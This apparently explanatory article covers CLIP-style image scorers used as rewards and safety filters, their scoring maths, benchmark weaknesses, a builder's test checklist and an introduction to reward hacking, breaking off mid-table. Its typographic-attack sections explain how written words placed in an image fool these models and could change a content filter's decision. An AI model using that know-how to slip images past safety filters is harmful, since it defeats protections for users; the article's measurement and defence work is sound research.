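# Contrastive vision-language models as image rewards and content filters, and how they fail

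## How a contrastive model scores an image

Contrastive vision-language models are neural networks that measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP gives a photograph of a dog a higher score with the caption "a dog on a beach" than with the caption "a bowl of soup". Developers of text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from written prompts, use this score to choose the best of several outputs and to select training pictures. They also train generators to produce pictures that score higher, and build filters against unsafe pictures on the same network.

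A scorer is any model that turns an image, with or without its prompt, into a single number for use as a reward or content filter. CLIP can be used as a scorer without further training, and several of the other most widely used scorers are CLIP models trained further on human ratings or choices. All of them measure what people want from an image only indirectly, and many of the faults in their scores come from how the scorers were built.

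### Two encoders and one loss

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query, so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones.

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. Both lists have the same length (512 numbers in one of the smaller versions), and each is the embedding of its picture or caption. Neither encoder has access to the other's input. The two meet only at the end, when the program compares the embeddings by their cosine similarity:

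$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here u is the image embedding, v is the text embedding, and the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between the vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the two-number embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

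Training works on batches. From a batch of N matching pairs the program forms all N × N combinations of image and caption, of which N are right and the rest wrong. Writing s(i, j) for the cosine between image i and caption j, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(i,i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(i,j)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s(i,i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(j,i)/\tau}}\right]$$

In the first term, each image is a multiple-choice question with the N captions as answers, and in the second, each caption is a question with the N images as answers. The temperature τ controls how strongly a small difference in cosine affects the probabilities. It is learned in training, and Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

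An earlier network, trained to predict the caption word by word, learned to recognise object categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words occurred, regardless of order. Replacing the simpler network's prediction task with the contrastive comparison made learning another four times more efficient.

A batch of three shows the arithmetic. The cosines below are invented, but they lie in the range that CLIP produces in practice.

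| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red car" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Photo of a car | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Photo of soup | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

With a multiplier 1/τ of 20, the dog's row becomes 6, 3 and 2, and the exponentials of these are about 403, 20 and 7. The right caption gets 403/431, or 94% of the probability, which gives a loss of 0.07. The soup photo's row becomes 3.2, 4.0 and 4.8, so the right caption gets only 61% and the loss is 0.50. Averaged over the three rows and three columns, the loss is 0.20, compared with 1.10 for pure guessing. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosines on the diagonal and lower the others, and most of the adjustment goes to the soup, where the loss is largest. With a multiplier of 100, the soup photo's right caption would get 98% with the same cosines.

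The loss only requires the right caption to score higher than the other captions in the batch. It therefore doesn't give a single cosine similarity, such as 0.24, a fixed meaning. It also doesn't measure beauty, realism or decency, except to the extent that web captions happen to reflect them. A random batch rarely contains two captions that differ only in word order or in a number, so an encoder can reach a low loss while ignoring such differences.

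### The raw CLIP score

The simplest scorer is the cosine itself. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed it as a way to grade machine-written captions without human reference captions. They never observed a negative cosine, and most values lay between zero and about 0.4, so they stretched the scale:

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(u, v),\, 0)$$

The dog photo above, with a cosine of 0.30, gets 0.75. This scoring method agreed with one set of expert ratings slightly better than the best earlier metric, which, unlike this one, used references (a rank correlation of 51.2 against 50.1, where 100 is perfect agreement). A single consumer graphics card handled about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute.

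Hessel and colleagues used the score to judge different texts for a fixed image. The raw score does less well at judging different images for a fixed prompt, which is the comparison people who build generators need. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, ranked six generators by their own judgement of the images and compared that ranking with the one by average CLIP score. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came first by CLIP score but fourth in the human ranking, and the rank correlation was 0.60. Six generators make a small sample, but the mismatch is what one would expect from a score that depends on little besides how well an image's content matches the words.

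CLIP also can't score long captions in full, because its text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and software cuts off the rest. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) found that, because of this limit, the standard CLIP score tracked human votes poorly on long, detailed captions. For *MONET*, their open collection of 103.8 million image-text pairs for training generators, they switched to LongCLIP, a variant that accepts longer text.

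### The aesthetic predictor

An image embedding holds more than a caption needs, and a very small extra model can read other properties from it. The most widely used example comes from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, trained several small models to predict how people had answered the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The input was the embedding from one version of CLIP (ViT-L/14), and the final choice was a linear model:

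$$a(\text{image}) = w \cdot u + b$$

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b and leaves CLIP unchanged. The formula doesn't include the prompt, so an attractive landscape gets the same high score whether the user requested a landscape or a bicycle.

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace where the ratings came from. Of the 428,632 training images, about 60% are photographs from dpchallenge.com, an English-language photography contest site, with about 210 votes each. Another 34% are AI-generated pictures rated by 294 volunteers, mostly with one rating per picture. The last 6% are images from a logo dataset with 18 raters. The contest votes measured how good a photograph was for a given theme, while the other two sets measured how much people liked an image in general, but the predictor was trained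 on all three as if they measured the same thing. Schuhmann chose the linear model by eye. Some more complex models had slightly lower prediction error, but he found the linear one's results the most appealing when he used it to sort LAION's images.

### Training on people's choices

Ratings from 1 to 10 vary with the rater's mood and habits. Choosing the better of two images is easier, and a preference model is a scorer that learns from such choices. The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. For a prompt x and two images, of which people preferred the first, y₁, to the second, y₂, it sets

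$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x, y_1) - s(x, y_2))}}, \qquad L = -\log P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

where s is the score. If the preferred image scores one point higher than the other, the model assigns the actual choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss 1.31. Training raises the score of chosen images and lowers that of rejected ones until the predicted probabilities fit the data.

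The loss depends only on differences between the scores of images for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change the loss, so these choices do not directly show whether a score of 22 for one prompt is better or worse than a score of 21 for another.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected image preferences through a web application. A user typed a prompt, received two images and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. The training set held 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. The paper's scorer, PickScore, keeps CLIP's architecture, with one encoder for the prompt and one for the image. It multiplies the dot product of their outputs by a learned multiplier to get the score. A softmax over the two images' scores gives the probability that the user prefers each image, which for two images is the Bradley-Terry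 formula. For ties, the training target is 50% for each image. Training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the CLIP model it started from and 68.0% for human judges. Kirstain et al. call this superhuman, but the judges were friends and colleagues who did not know what the users had in mind. Kirstain et al. also noticed that PickScore often chose the prettier picture when CLIP chose the one more faithful to the prompt.

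HPSv2 uses the same method with paid annotators. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, collected 798,090 choices over about 434,000 images, which came from nine generators and a set of real photographs. They had ChatGPT rewrite many of the prompts because users' prompts were full of stock style words; the artist Greg Rutkowski's name appeared in about 15% of them. Then they fine-tuned the upper layers of a large CLIP model with the same two-image loss. HPSv2 matched 83.3% of the choices in their test set, where two individual annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time. The 83.3% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Wu and colleagues also used the test set to tune the training settings.

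On Wu and colleagues' test set, the aesthetic predictor, which takes no prompt, got 76.8% of the choices right, while raw CLIP got only 65.1%. On Pick-a-Pic's test set the order is reversed, and the aesthetic predictor does no better than chance. The difference probably comes from the choice of images. Wu and colleagues' pairs often set a weak generator against a strong one, and the better-looking image usually wins whatever the prompt was. Pick-a-Pic's users compared images from generators of more similar quality, so appearance alone decided fewer of their choices. A scorer's measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on which pairs it is tested on.

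### Scorers that are not strictly contrastive

PickScore and HPSv2 share CLIP's basic limit, which is that the image encoder compresses the whole picture into one vector before the prompt has any influence. Xu and colleagues removed this limit in ImageReward by starting from BLIP, a vision-language model whose text network can draw on separate parts of the image through cross-attention, which weights image regions by their relevance to each word. A small network then turns the combined result into one score. ImageReward is also trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, on 136,892 pairs that annotators ranked for 8,878 prompts. With the same training data, a BLIP base gave 65.1% accuracy and a CLIP base 63.0%. ImageReward is slower in bulk use because it can't encode an image once and reuse the result for every prompt.

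Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) moved further from CLIP with *HPSv3*, which they built on Qwen2-VL, a generative vision-language model that takes in images and text and writes text in reply. They judged the features of CLIP and BLIP too limited, and they considered earlier datasets out of date because most of the images came from Stable Diffusion and its relatives. Their own dataset has 1.17 million comparisons and includes high-quality photographs. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except for the pairs that came from users of the image generator Midjourney.

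Ma and colleagues also changed the loss. HPSv3 outputs a mean score and a spread for each image, and the loss averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the resulting range of scores. Suppose one image's mean score is two points higher than another's. With no spread, the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring image is 88%. With a spread of two points on each score, it falls to about 73%, so the loss is smaller when a person chose the other image. This limits how much doubtful labels change the scores.

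The table compares the six scorers. The last column gives accuracy on ImageReward's test pairs. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported these figures in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, except the one for the aesthetic predictor, which comes from Wu and colleagues.

| Scorer | Base network | Prompt as input | Human data | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | CLIP | yes | none | 57.1% |
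| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP image encoder, linear head | no | ratings of 428,632 images | 57.4% |
| PickScore | CLIP | yes | 583,747 examples | 61.6% |
| ImageReward | BLIP, cross-attention | yes | 136,892 pairs | 65.1% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | yes | 798,090 choices | 65.7% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | yes | 1.17 million comparisons | 66.8% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Two of ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other on about 65% of pairs, so the best scorers are already near the rate at which people agree, and a gap of a point or two between scorers means little. HPSv3 uses a much larger base model than CLIP and more training data, and it scores about one point higher than HPSv2 on this test.

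### Four jobs around a generator

Most current image generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models. They start with random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, a network takes the noisy state and the prompt, predicts the noise or the direction of change, and moves the state a little closer to a picture. These steps usually operate on a compressed form of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. A scorer normally receives only the finished picture.

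The first use of a scorer is as the reward in training, where an algorithm adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. Contrastive encoders are still common rewards. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained generators on CLIP, PickScore and an updated HPSv2, along with automatic checks that the objects in the picture fit the prompt and that lettering is spelled correctly. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) group current rewards by how they are built, into encoders such as CLIP and BLIP, large multimodal language models, and outside tools such as object detectors. Recent training recipes often combine these types.

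A large vision-language model can also score images with no extra training. Su and colleagues asked such a model "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt, and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was far better than the older scorers at checking a picture's content, but it predicted human preferences no better than raw CLIP (56.6% on the ImageReward pairs). Large models have replaced the older scorers first for checking content, but they too need to learn from human choices to predict taste.

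In ranking, or best-of-n, the program makes n images for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the generator. Kirstain and colleagues varied the starting noise and the wording of the prompt, and used different scorers to choose among the images. People preferred PickScore's selection to raw CLIP's in 71.3% of comparisons and to the aesthetic predictor's in 85.1%. Ma and colleagues use HPSv3 in two rounds, first to find the generator that does best on the prompt and then to pick among that generator's images.

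Developers also use scorers to choose the images a generator trains on. LAION sorted its 2.37 billion images with English captions by predicted aesthetic score, and the developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it on the 600 million that scored 5 or higher. The same predictor is still used in 2026. Aubin and colleagues applied the same cut-off of 5 to their two largest sources, and NVIDIA's data-curation software includes the predictor as its *Aesthetic Classifier*, which scores CLIP embeddings to filter and rank images. According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION had not released a successor by January 2026.

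Contrastive models remain in use largely because they need less computation than large models. Once an image's embedding has been computed, scoring its aesthetics takes a few hundred multiplications, whereas a large model has to process every image from scratch. Large models have replaced older web text as a source of captions. Aubin and colleagues had several of them write new captions for every image that survived filtering, which took about 79% of the project's 175,000 GPU-hours. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used three large models to label the perceived gender of people in only a sample of 3 million image regions. They then fine-tuned SigLIP, a newer encoder of CLIP's type, on 100,000 of those labels, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and used it to label all 200 million regions.

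The scores are also used to block unsafe images. This practice goes back at least to *LAION-5B* (2022), which tagged images in its training data so that users could remove the unsafe ones. A safety checker can also filter a generator's output by comparing each finished image's score with a threshold to decide whether to block it before anyone receives it. The two uses overlap when generated images become training data. Aubin and colleagues added nearly 14 million synthetic images to their collection and screened them with the same detectors for sexual and other unsafe content that they had used on photographs from the web.

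## Checking what a scorer can and cannot see

All four uses rely on the score falling when an image stops matching its prompt. A scorer that agrees well with human choices may not do this, since it can often match those choices from the image's looks alone. A builder therefore needs tests in which only one thing changes.

### Word order

Suppose that a caption's embedding were simply the sum of one vector per word. "Red cube, blue sphere" would then have the embedding

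$$t = v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{cube}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{sphere}}$$

A scorer that only adds up the words in a caption would give any image the same score for "red cube, blue sphere" and "blue cube, red sphere". Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour, and raw CLIP comes close to it. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) compared CLIP's scores for a correct caption and for one with the attributes swapped. Guessing would pick the correct caption 50% of the time. CLIP scored it higher 56% of the time on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with coloured solids, and 51% and 50% on two sets of rendered animals.

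Two captions can get equal scores even if their embeddings differ. The gap between the scores is

$$u \cdot t_1 - u \cdot t_2 = u \cdot (t_1 - t_2)$$

which is zero whenever the difference between the captions is at right angles to the image embedding u. Take invented embeddings of four numbers:

| | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Caption "red cube, blue sphere" | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48, 0) |
| Caption "blue cube, red sphere" | (0.6, 0.64, −0.48, 0) |
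| Image of a red cube and a blue sphere | (0.6, 0.64, 0, 0.48) |
| Image of a blue cube and a red sphere | (0.6, 0.64, 0, −0.48) |

The third number encodes which colour belongs to which object for captions, and the fourth encodes it for images. All four combinations of image and caption have a cosine of 0.77, even though this information is present in both the image and the caption.

Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's failure is largely of this kind. They froze CLIP and trained a linear classifier for each object to predict that object's attribute (the cube's colour, for example) from the embedding alone. On combinations absent from the training set, the classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time from image embeddings and at least 99% from text embeddings. Random guessing, at 12% or 25% depending on the dataset, is too low a baseline, because a classifier that could detect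 which two colours were present, without knowing which object had which, would be right half the time. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained encoders to register attributes without linking them to objects. Classifiers on those embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so the image result is more convincing.

A search task supports the same conclusion. Each image showed many green spheres and red cubes, and half the images also contained one red sphere, which could not be identified by colour or shape alone. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. Matching the same images to captions did no better than chance.

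If both encoders hold the information but in different directions, rotating or stretching the embeddings from one encoder should align them with those from the other. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied every text embedding by a single learned matrix and left CLIP itself unchanged. In the invented example, a matrix that moves the third number into the fourth position raises the right caption's score to 1.00 and lowers the wrong one's to 0.54. They trained the real matrix on images with correct and swapped captions, and accuracy on unseen CLEVR combinations rose from 58% to 95%. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs, accuracy on swapped captions rose from 62% to 74%, close to the 75% that other researchers reached by retraining all of CLIP on swapped captions.

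The matrix has only 262,000 adjustable numbers, and a builder who has already stored many image embeddings can keep them all. But the matrix slightly lowers CLIP's accuracy at naming single objects. Koishigarina and colleagues did not use the corrected score to train or rank generators, so its value as a reward is unknown.

### One image, two prompts

Su and colleagues apply the same idea to the scorers that developers actually use as rewards. They keep the image fixed and compare the scores of a correct prompt and an incorrect one. To see why this is a cleaner test, split the score into a part a(x) that depends only on the image x and a part m(x, c) that depends on how well the image matches the prompt c:

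$$r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)$$

Suppose an attractive image that ignores the prompt has a = 3 and m = 0, while a plain image that follows it has a = 1 and m = 1. The attractive image scores higher, 3 to 2. When two prompts are compared for the same image, a(x) is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the result depends only on the match.

Su and colleagues built their pairs from existing benchmarks of visual understanding. Winoground uses captions that mention the same things in different arrangements. SugarCrepe alters a caption by adding something false, replacing an item or swapping attributes. The other four sets concern position and number. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the correct prompt scored higher.

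| Task | CLIP | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 55.4 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 56.8 | 66.9 | 83.4 |
| SugarCrepe, something added | 89.9 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 96.1 | 79.9 | 98.3 |
| SugarCrepe, something replaced | 85.4 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 88.4 | 78.2 | 95.4 |
| SugarCrepe, attributes swapped | 71.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 95.7 |
| Position (CVBench) | 53.5 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 51.8 | 79.1 | 89.2 |
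| Position (WhatsUp) | 48.9 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| Counting (CVBench) | 57.8 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Counting (CountBench) | 82.6 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 85.9 |

The four older scorers perform at chance level on position and do little better on Winoground. They are much better at detecting when a caption mentions something absent from the picture, and CLIP, HPSv2 and ImageReward all beat the newer HPSv3 on that task. Counting accuracy varies by benchmark. CLIP gets 82.6% on one and 57.8% on the other, so a good result on a single counting test is weak evidence that a scorer can count.

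These results apply better to simple prompts than to complicated ones. To score an image for "a cat on a sofa", a scorer mainly has to detect a cat and a sofa. If the prompt is "a cat to the left of two dogs", PickScore may correctly penalise an image without dogs but still be unable to tell left from right.

### What preference training removes

The last two columns of the table suggest a problem with replacing CLIP with a larger model. Su and colleagues describe HPSv3 as Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on human preferences. The training improved its preference predictions, but its accuracy is 16.6 points lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's on Winoground and 23.5 points lower on swapped attributes. According to Ma and colleagues, HPSv3 started from the older Qwen2-VL, so the difference in base models may explain some of this gap.

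Su and colleagues' own training runs avoid that uncertainty. They trained Qwen3-2B, a smaller vision-language model, on ImageReward's human comparisons, and its average over the eight tasks fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. SmolVLM2, a model with a different design, fell from 76.1% to 69.4% after the same training.

The usual ways to limit forgetting helped little. Training fewer layers, or updating only a small number of parameters, preserved slightly more visual understanding but made the preference predictions worse. Averaging the weights of the original and trained models gave worse results on the visual tasks than a straight line between the two models' results would predict. Keeping the model's "Yes" probability as the score and training it directly preserved most of the visual ability, but accuracy on human preferences was about two points lower.

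Su and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the training data, since a model can fit ordinary preference pairs by learning what attractive pictures look like. Their remedy, *CrossPairs*, adds pairs with one image and two prompts. They generated the wrong prompts automatically from existing question-and-answer datasets by swapping colours, reversing "left" and "right", or changing a count by one. The final training set had 119,765 ordinary pairs and 37,444 of the new kind, all trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

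| Test | Qwen3-2B before training | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageReward pairs) | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Average of the eight visual tasks | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| Position (CVBench) | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| Position (WhatsUp) | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| Counting (CVBench) | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |

CrossPairs restored the average without lowering preference accuracy, though it made one of the position tests worse. The visual tasks have the same format as the added training pairs, which could inflate the method's scores. MJ-Bench is a fairer check, in which people judged which of two generated images fits a prompt better. Accuracy on MJ-Bench rose from 62.4% to 68.0%, and it also rose on prompts about actions, which none of the added pairs covered.

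The CrossPairs scorer also chose better images on GenEval, a benchmark whose prompts specify objects, colours, numbers and positions. Su and colleagues generated 50 images per prompt with SD-Turbo and kept the one each scorer rated highest. The CrossPairs scorer's choices were correct 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for HPSv3 and 57.9% for HPSv2. With FLUX.1-Schnell, its choices were correct 78.1% of the time, and raw CLIP came second at 75.7%.

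The difference was much larger when the score was used to train a generator. With the scorer trained only on preference pairs, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% to 39% between the 10th and 50th training steps. With the CrossPairs scorer, it reached 61.5%. A weakness that lowers ranking results by a point or two can therefore do far more harm in training, so a builder should require better test results from a scorer used to train a generator.

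Su and colleagues tried only one data mixture and only small vision-language models. They say the same pairs would also work for CLIP-style encoders, but they did not train any.

### Writing inside the picture

A contrastive encoder can also respond too strongly to words in an image. Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied units in CLIP that respond to the same concept in several forms, including its written name, which makes CLIP easy to mislead. In the best-known demonstration, researchers put a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod (The Decoder, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*). CLIP also classified a picture of a dog with the word "pizza" as a pizza. These typographic attacks need no access to the model and no technical skill.

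A scorer may give a higher score to an image with the prompt's words written on it than to one that shows what the words describe. The same weakness could let someone change a filter's decision by adding a word to the image.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 99 contrastive models. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 images cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. Each photograph also has a version with a blank note and one with the word added digitally. The test compares the image's cosine similarity to the object's name with its similarity to the word on the note.

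With a blank note, most models were right nearly every time. Handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average and digital lettering by 36. OpenAI's original CLIP models did especially badly:

| Model and training data | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, higher resolution (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (LAION-2B) | 99.4% | 70.9% |
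| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (WebLI) | 99.2% | 81.4% |

An accuracy of 40% means that the model chose the written word over the object in most of the pictures. The test is somewhat harsh, because the word "taxi" does appear in the photograph and the model can't answer "a clock with a note". A scorer is similarly restricted, though, because it outputs only a single number.

Larger contrastive models were not generally more robust, but training data made a clear difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models with the same architecture trained on different web collections. The model trained on an unfiltered collection was right on 88.7% of the images with handwritten words. Accuracy was 71.2% for the model trained on the same collection after its developers had used OpenAI's CLIP to keep only pairs with high cosine similarity. This is probably because CLIP gives a high score to an image that contains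 its own caption, so the filter keeps many such images and the new model also learns to rely on written text.

Generative vision-language models are also vulnerable. Small versions of LLaVA, an open model built on one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, lost around 40 to 60 points, while GPT-4o, from 2024, lost fewer than three. Replacing a CLIP scorer with a large model can therefore help a lot, but a builder has to test the particular model.

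### The attention heads that carry written words

The image encoder in most CLIP models is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and represents each as a vector. An extra vector, the class token, collects information from these patches. In each layer, small units called attention heads each assign weights to the patches and add a weighted mixture of their contents to the class token. After the last layer, the class token becomes the image's embedding.

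In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced information about written words through these layers. They printed misleading words on photographs and trained linear classifiers on the class token after every layer. Information about the depicted object built up gradually, while information about the word was nearly absent at first and rose sharply in the second half of the network. They then measured what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on the area with writing. The share was unusually high for a few heads, all in the later layers.

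Their defence switches such heads off one at a time, starting with the one that attends most to writing, by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. It skips a head if switching it off doesn't improve accuracy on attacked images, and it stops when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by a percentage point. The procedure needs no retraining, and it never switched off more than about 10% of a model's heads.

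To confirm that these heads cause the error, Hufe and colleagues also varied how strongly the heads attended to the patches. The more they attended to the patches, the more likely the model was to choose the printed word over the object. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with misleading notes, switching the heads off raised the accuracy of five CLIP models by 12 to 17 points, to between 62% and 73%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs changed by less than one point.

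Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find the attention heads that respond to written text without using labelled images. They train a small network that breaks each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any image. A feature for mallards is active on images that look alike, while a feature for a written word is active on images that have little in common except the lettering. Heads with many features of this second kind are candidates for removal. They also measure how strongly the image patches containing text activate each feature.

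Averaged over five CLIP models, accuracy on RTA-100 was 55.1% with no defence, 66.1% with Dyslexify and 70.8% with the better of Liu and colleagues' two measures. Their refinement suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. On the largest model, this reduced the worst accuracy loss on ordinary photographs from 2.9 points to 0.4 and kept most of the protection.

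Close to 30% of the attacked photographs still fool the defended models. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) say that completely removing the weakness from CLIP or successors such as SigLIP is an open problem. Dyslexify protects only the class token, so it may do little for ImageReward and large vision-language models, which use information from separate patches where the written word remains available. Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around their defence.

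The repair also has a drawback for image generation. If a prompt requests a shop sign with the word "bakery", a scorer that can't detect lettering can't score the correct sign above one with the wrong word. Developers who need correct lettering could use the altered encoder for the general score and a separate text-recognition program to check the words.

### Richly detailed images

A scorer may also penalise detail that people like. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, had a language model expand 800 short prompts with fitting descriptions of style, light and texture, then generated images from both versions with six generators. The images from the expanded prompts were richer, but CLIP, BLIP and the preference models they tested gave them lower scores on average.

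Their explanation treats the CLIP score as a ratio of information. Let I(v; t) be the information that image v and text t share, I(v|t) the further information in the image, and I(t) the information in the text:

$$\text{CLIP}(v, t) \approx \frac{I(v; t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v; t) + I(v \mid t)\big)}}$$

Suppose the text holds 4 units. A plain image that shares 3 of them and adds 1 scores 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. A richer image that shares 3.5 and adds 5.5 scores 3.5/√(4 × 9) = 0.58, even though it covers more of the prompt. The formula is an analogy, since CLIP's training doesn't force its cosines to follow it. But it predicts the direction of the effect.

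The size of the effect varies greatly between scorers. For one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and the ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914. The PickScore average fell only from 22.03 to 22.01, and the HPSv2 average from 0.277 to 0.276. The average score from the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, rose from 6.56 to 6.78. The evidence for a penalty is therefore reasonable for raw CLIP and ImageReward but weak for PickScore and HPSv2.

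Ba and colleagues propose a different training target, the Image-Contained-Text (ICT) score, which measures how much of the prompt an image contains and doesn't penalise additions. For ordinary images the target is

$$C(I, P) = \min\left(\frac{\text{CLIP}(I, P)}{\theta},\, 1\right)$$

where I is the image, P the prompt and θ a threshold above which the image counts as fully matching. Images from expanded prompts get the full score of 1 automatically. A second model, which takes only the image, then learns to rank images by quality.

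The combined scorer reached 88.8% accuracy on Ba and colleagues' test, compared with 79.0% for PickScore. Most of that lead comes from pairs in which the researchers themselves had labelled the image from the expanded prompt as better. Those images also came from a newer generator than the images they were paired with, so a scorer could pick them correctly just by recognising that generator's style. On the pairs that people had judged, the combined scorer got 66.4% and PickScore 74.8%.

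Better evidence comes from using the scorer as a reward. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the generator trained on the combined score to one trained on PickScore in 71.4% of comparisons. This supports the method as a reward for that generator, but the accuracy figures provide little evidence about whether it predicts taste better in general.

### A test before use

Builders can turn the published experiments into a short check. They should run it on the exact version of the scorer they plan to use, with images like those it will process.

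1. Collect about 200 images with correct captions, and give each a second caption that mentions an object not in the picture. The correct caption should win in at least 80% of cases, as it does for CLIP and PickScore. A much lower figure suggests a fault in the set-up, such as captions that exceed the encoder's length limit.
2. Repeat the comparison with swapped attributes, then with reversed positions, then with a count that is off by one. Record each result separately. With 200 pairs, pure guessing gives between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so a result in that range is no evidence of ability.
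3. If the scorer is a fine-tuned model, run the same pairs on the model it started from. A large drop means that preference training has removed something the job may need.
4. Add a blank label to each image, then a label with an unrelated word, then one with the prompt's own words. Count how often the writing changes which image or caption wins. Digital lettering is good enough, though for contrastive models it overstates the effect of handwriting somewhat.
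5. Generate images from a short prompt and from an expanded version of it, with the same generator and starting noise. Score both against the short prompt, and have people choose between them without seeing the scores.

Visual artefacts, such as malformed hands, and the perceived race or gender of the people shown need tests of their own.

The builder should use the results to choose which prompts the scorer handles. A scorer that passes the first step but fails on positions can still rank images of single objects, but prompts that specify an arrangement or a number need another scorer or an object detector. If adding a label with the prompt's words to an image reliably raises its score, the builder should not train a generator on that scorer without a separate check for unrequested text.

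## Ways of optimising images against a score

A scorer's flaws do little harm when it only grades a few ordinary images, but they matter more when a program searches for high scores, because the search also finds images that score highly by mistake. Researchers use the term reward hacking when the score rises while the images get worse by the standard the score is meant to measure.

The table lists the five main kinds of search that developers use, roughly in order of increasing pressure on the images. The scorer's gradient, in the third column, is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, that shows how fast the score would rise as that value increased. Computing it requires the scorer's weights and a score that changes smoothly with the image.

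| Method | What it changes | Scorer's gradient | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
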